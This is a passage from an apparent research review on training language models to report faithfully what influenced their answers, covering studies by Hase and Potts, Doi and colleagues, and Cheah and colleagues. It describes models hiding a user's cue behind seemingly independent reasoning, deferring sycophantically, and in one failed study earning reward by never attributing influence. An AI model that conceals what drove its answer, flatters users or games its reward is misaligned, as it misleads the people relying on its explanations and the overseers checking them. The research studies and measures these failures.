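4. **Rewrite reasoning that misled the simulator.** An untrained copy of the first model rewrites the text to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
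5. **Train the model.** Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The score for a rationale r is

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise,

where x and y are the original question and answer, x′ and y′ are the changed question and the model's answer to it, and g is the simulator's prediction. The simulator also makes a prediction without the rationale. A rationale that corrects this prediction, or spoils it, has five times the usual weight in training.

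The model's own answers determine whether a prediction is right. The reward therefore penalises reasoning that fails to make clear that the cue changed the answer, as well as reasoning that suggests the cue mattered when it had no effect.

In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion but argued for "no" as though it had reached that view on its own. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but did so openly. It first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

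Hase and Potts score the results by the geometric mean of two rates:

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If the simulator detects 90% of the influenced answers but correctly identifies only 40% of the others as uninfluenced, G is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. With GPT-OSS-120B, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, one of the four, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting was much less effective. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt, which described the test itself, raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

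The gains carried over to cues and subjects outside the training data. On new cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller GPT-OSS model trained on general exam questions improved from 25% to 72% on medical ones. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

The method helped much less with other kinds of change. On cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, even though Hase and Potts trained on those same cues. When a language model wrote varied new questions in place of the cues, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points at best. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers and not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these questions, and training on the questions did not help with cues. Hase and Potts suggest that a model can't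 explain the relevant factor if it can't anticipate what will change.

The training signal and the test overlap somewhat, since both use a simulator's predictions. This is less of a problem than in CRAFT or VERITAS, because the predictions are scored against the model's behaviour rather than another model's assessment of the text. Still, the rewritten reasoning comes from a copy of the model that was told to state the cue's influence. Like InstructRAG's rationales, it is written after the answer, but it must pass a test against the model's behaviour.

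Hase and Potts's method could extend to rationales over retrieved passages, though they did not test it on them. For example, the changed input might name the Medway in document 2. If the rationale credited document 2, the simulator would predict "Medway", and the rationale would fail if the model still answered "Thames". This reward could therefore penalise a false credit that CRAFT would reward. It would also have the same weakness with implausible facts as the value-swapping test.

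### Learning which parts of the input matter

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed explanations directly from measurements of the model. They hid each word w of a text x in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

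They then trained two Tulu 2 models to identify the word that most influenced an answer. Depending on the version, the model had to name the word, hide it, or replace it so that the model's own answer would change. For instance, if "hate" most influenced a judgement that "I hate waking up early" is negative, the model learned to answer "hate".

An explanation passed the test if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer. On tweets labelled by sentiment, the 13-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for explanations that named words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for those that hid words, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for those that replaced words. These rates are low partly because hiding the most influential word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the constructed explanations for naming and hiding words passed only 30.4% of the time.

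Learning to name influential words in tweets also raised the pass rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. Gains from the other two styles did not carry over reliably to new tasks, although training in one style often helped with another on the same task. For naming and hiding words, the test is close to the training signal, since both depend on the effect of removing a word.

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their figures show large losses in some cases. For the 13-billion-parameter model trained to name words, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics. The study did not use retrieved passages or chains of thought, and a one-word explanation is far simpler than a rationale that combines several documents.

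Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, compared learning to detect an influence with learning to report it. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" suggests that Jordan wanted to help, but adding "secretly" might make the model answer that Jordan wanted to take credit.

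One kind of training taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict, with a yes or no, whether the insertion had changed their answer. The other used reinforcement learning on written explanations, with a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation or, for the yes-or-no task, between actual and predicted influence. If half the insertions change the answer and the model is right for 80% of each kind, the correlation is 0.6.

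For inserted words, learning to predict influence raised the correlation from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But these models still failed to mention the influences when explaining an answer. Reinforcement learning taught them to mention the influences, with correlations of 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For users' opinions, the paper gives the same results for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, which looks like a reporting error.

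Training improved reporting on new datasets but hardly at all on new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.18 on users' opinions, and training on opinions did not help with inserted words. Cheah and colleagues did not measure changes in task accuracy or test retrieved passages. They also labelled which insertions were influential before training began and did not update these labels as the model changed. The scores could therefore have risen partly because the model's answers moved towards the old labels.

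Each explanation in this study comes after the answer and in a separate context, so the training addresses only whether the explanation reports what influenced the answer, not whether the explanation helped cause it.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use the same reward for attributing answers to outside information, such as suggestions in the prompt. Throughout training, the model attributed 2% to 5% of the influenced answers to that information, close to the untrained rate. About 79% of the attempts were not influenced, so a model that never credited anything already earned most of the reward. Cheah and colleagues had avoided this problem by making half of their examples influential. The model could also earn the reward by ignoring the suggestion, which made "none" the correct attribution. Its answer accuracy rose from 63% to 79% during training, so it may have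 become better at answering but no better at identifying what had influenced it.
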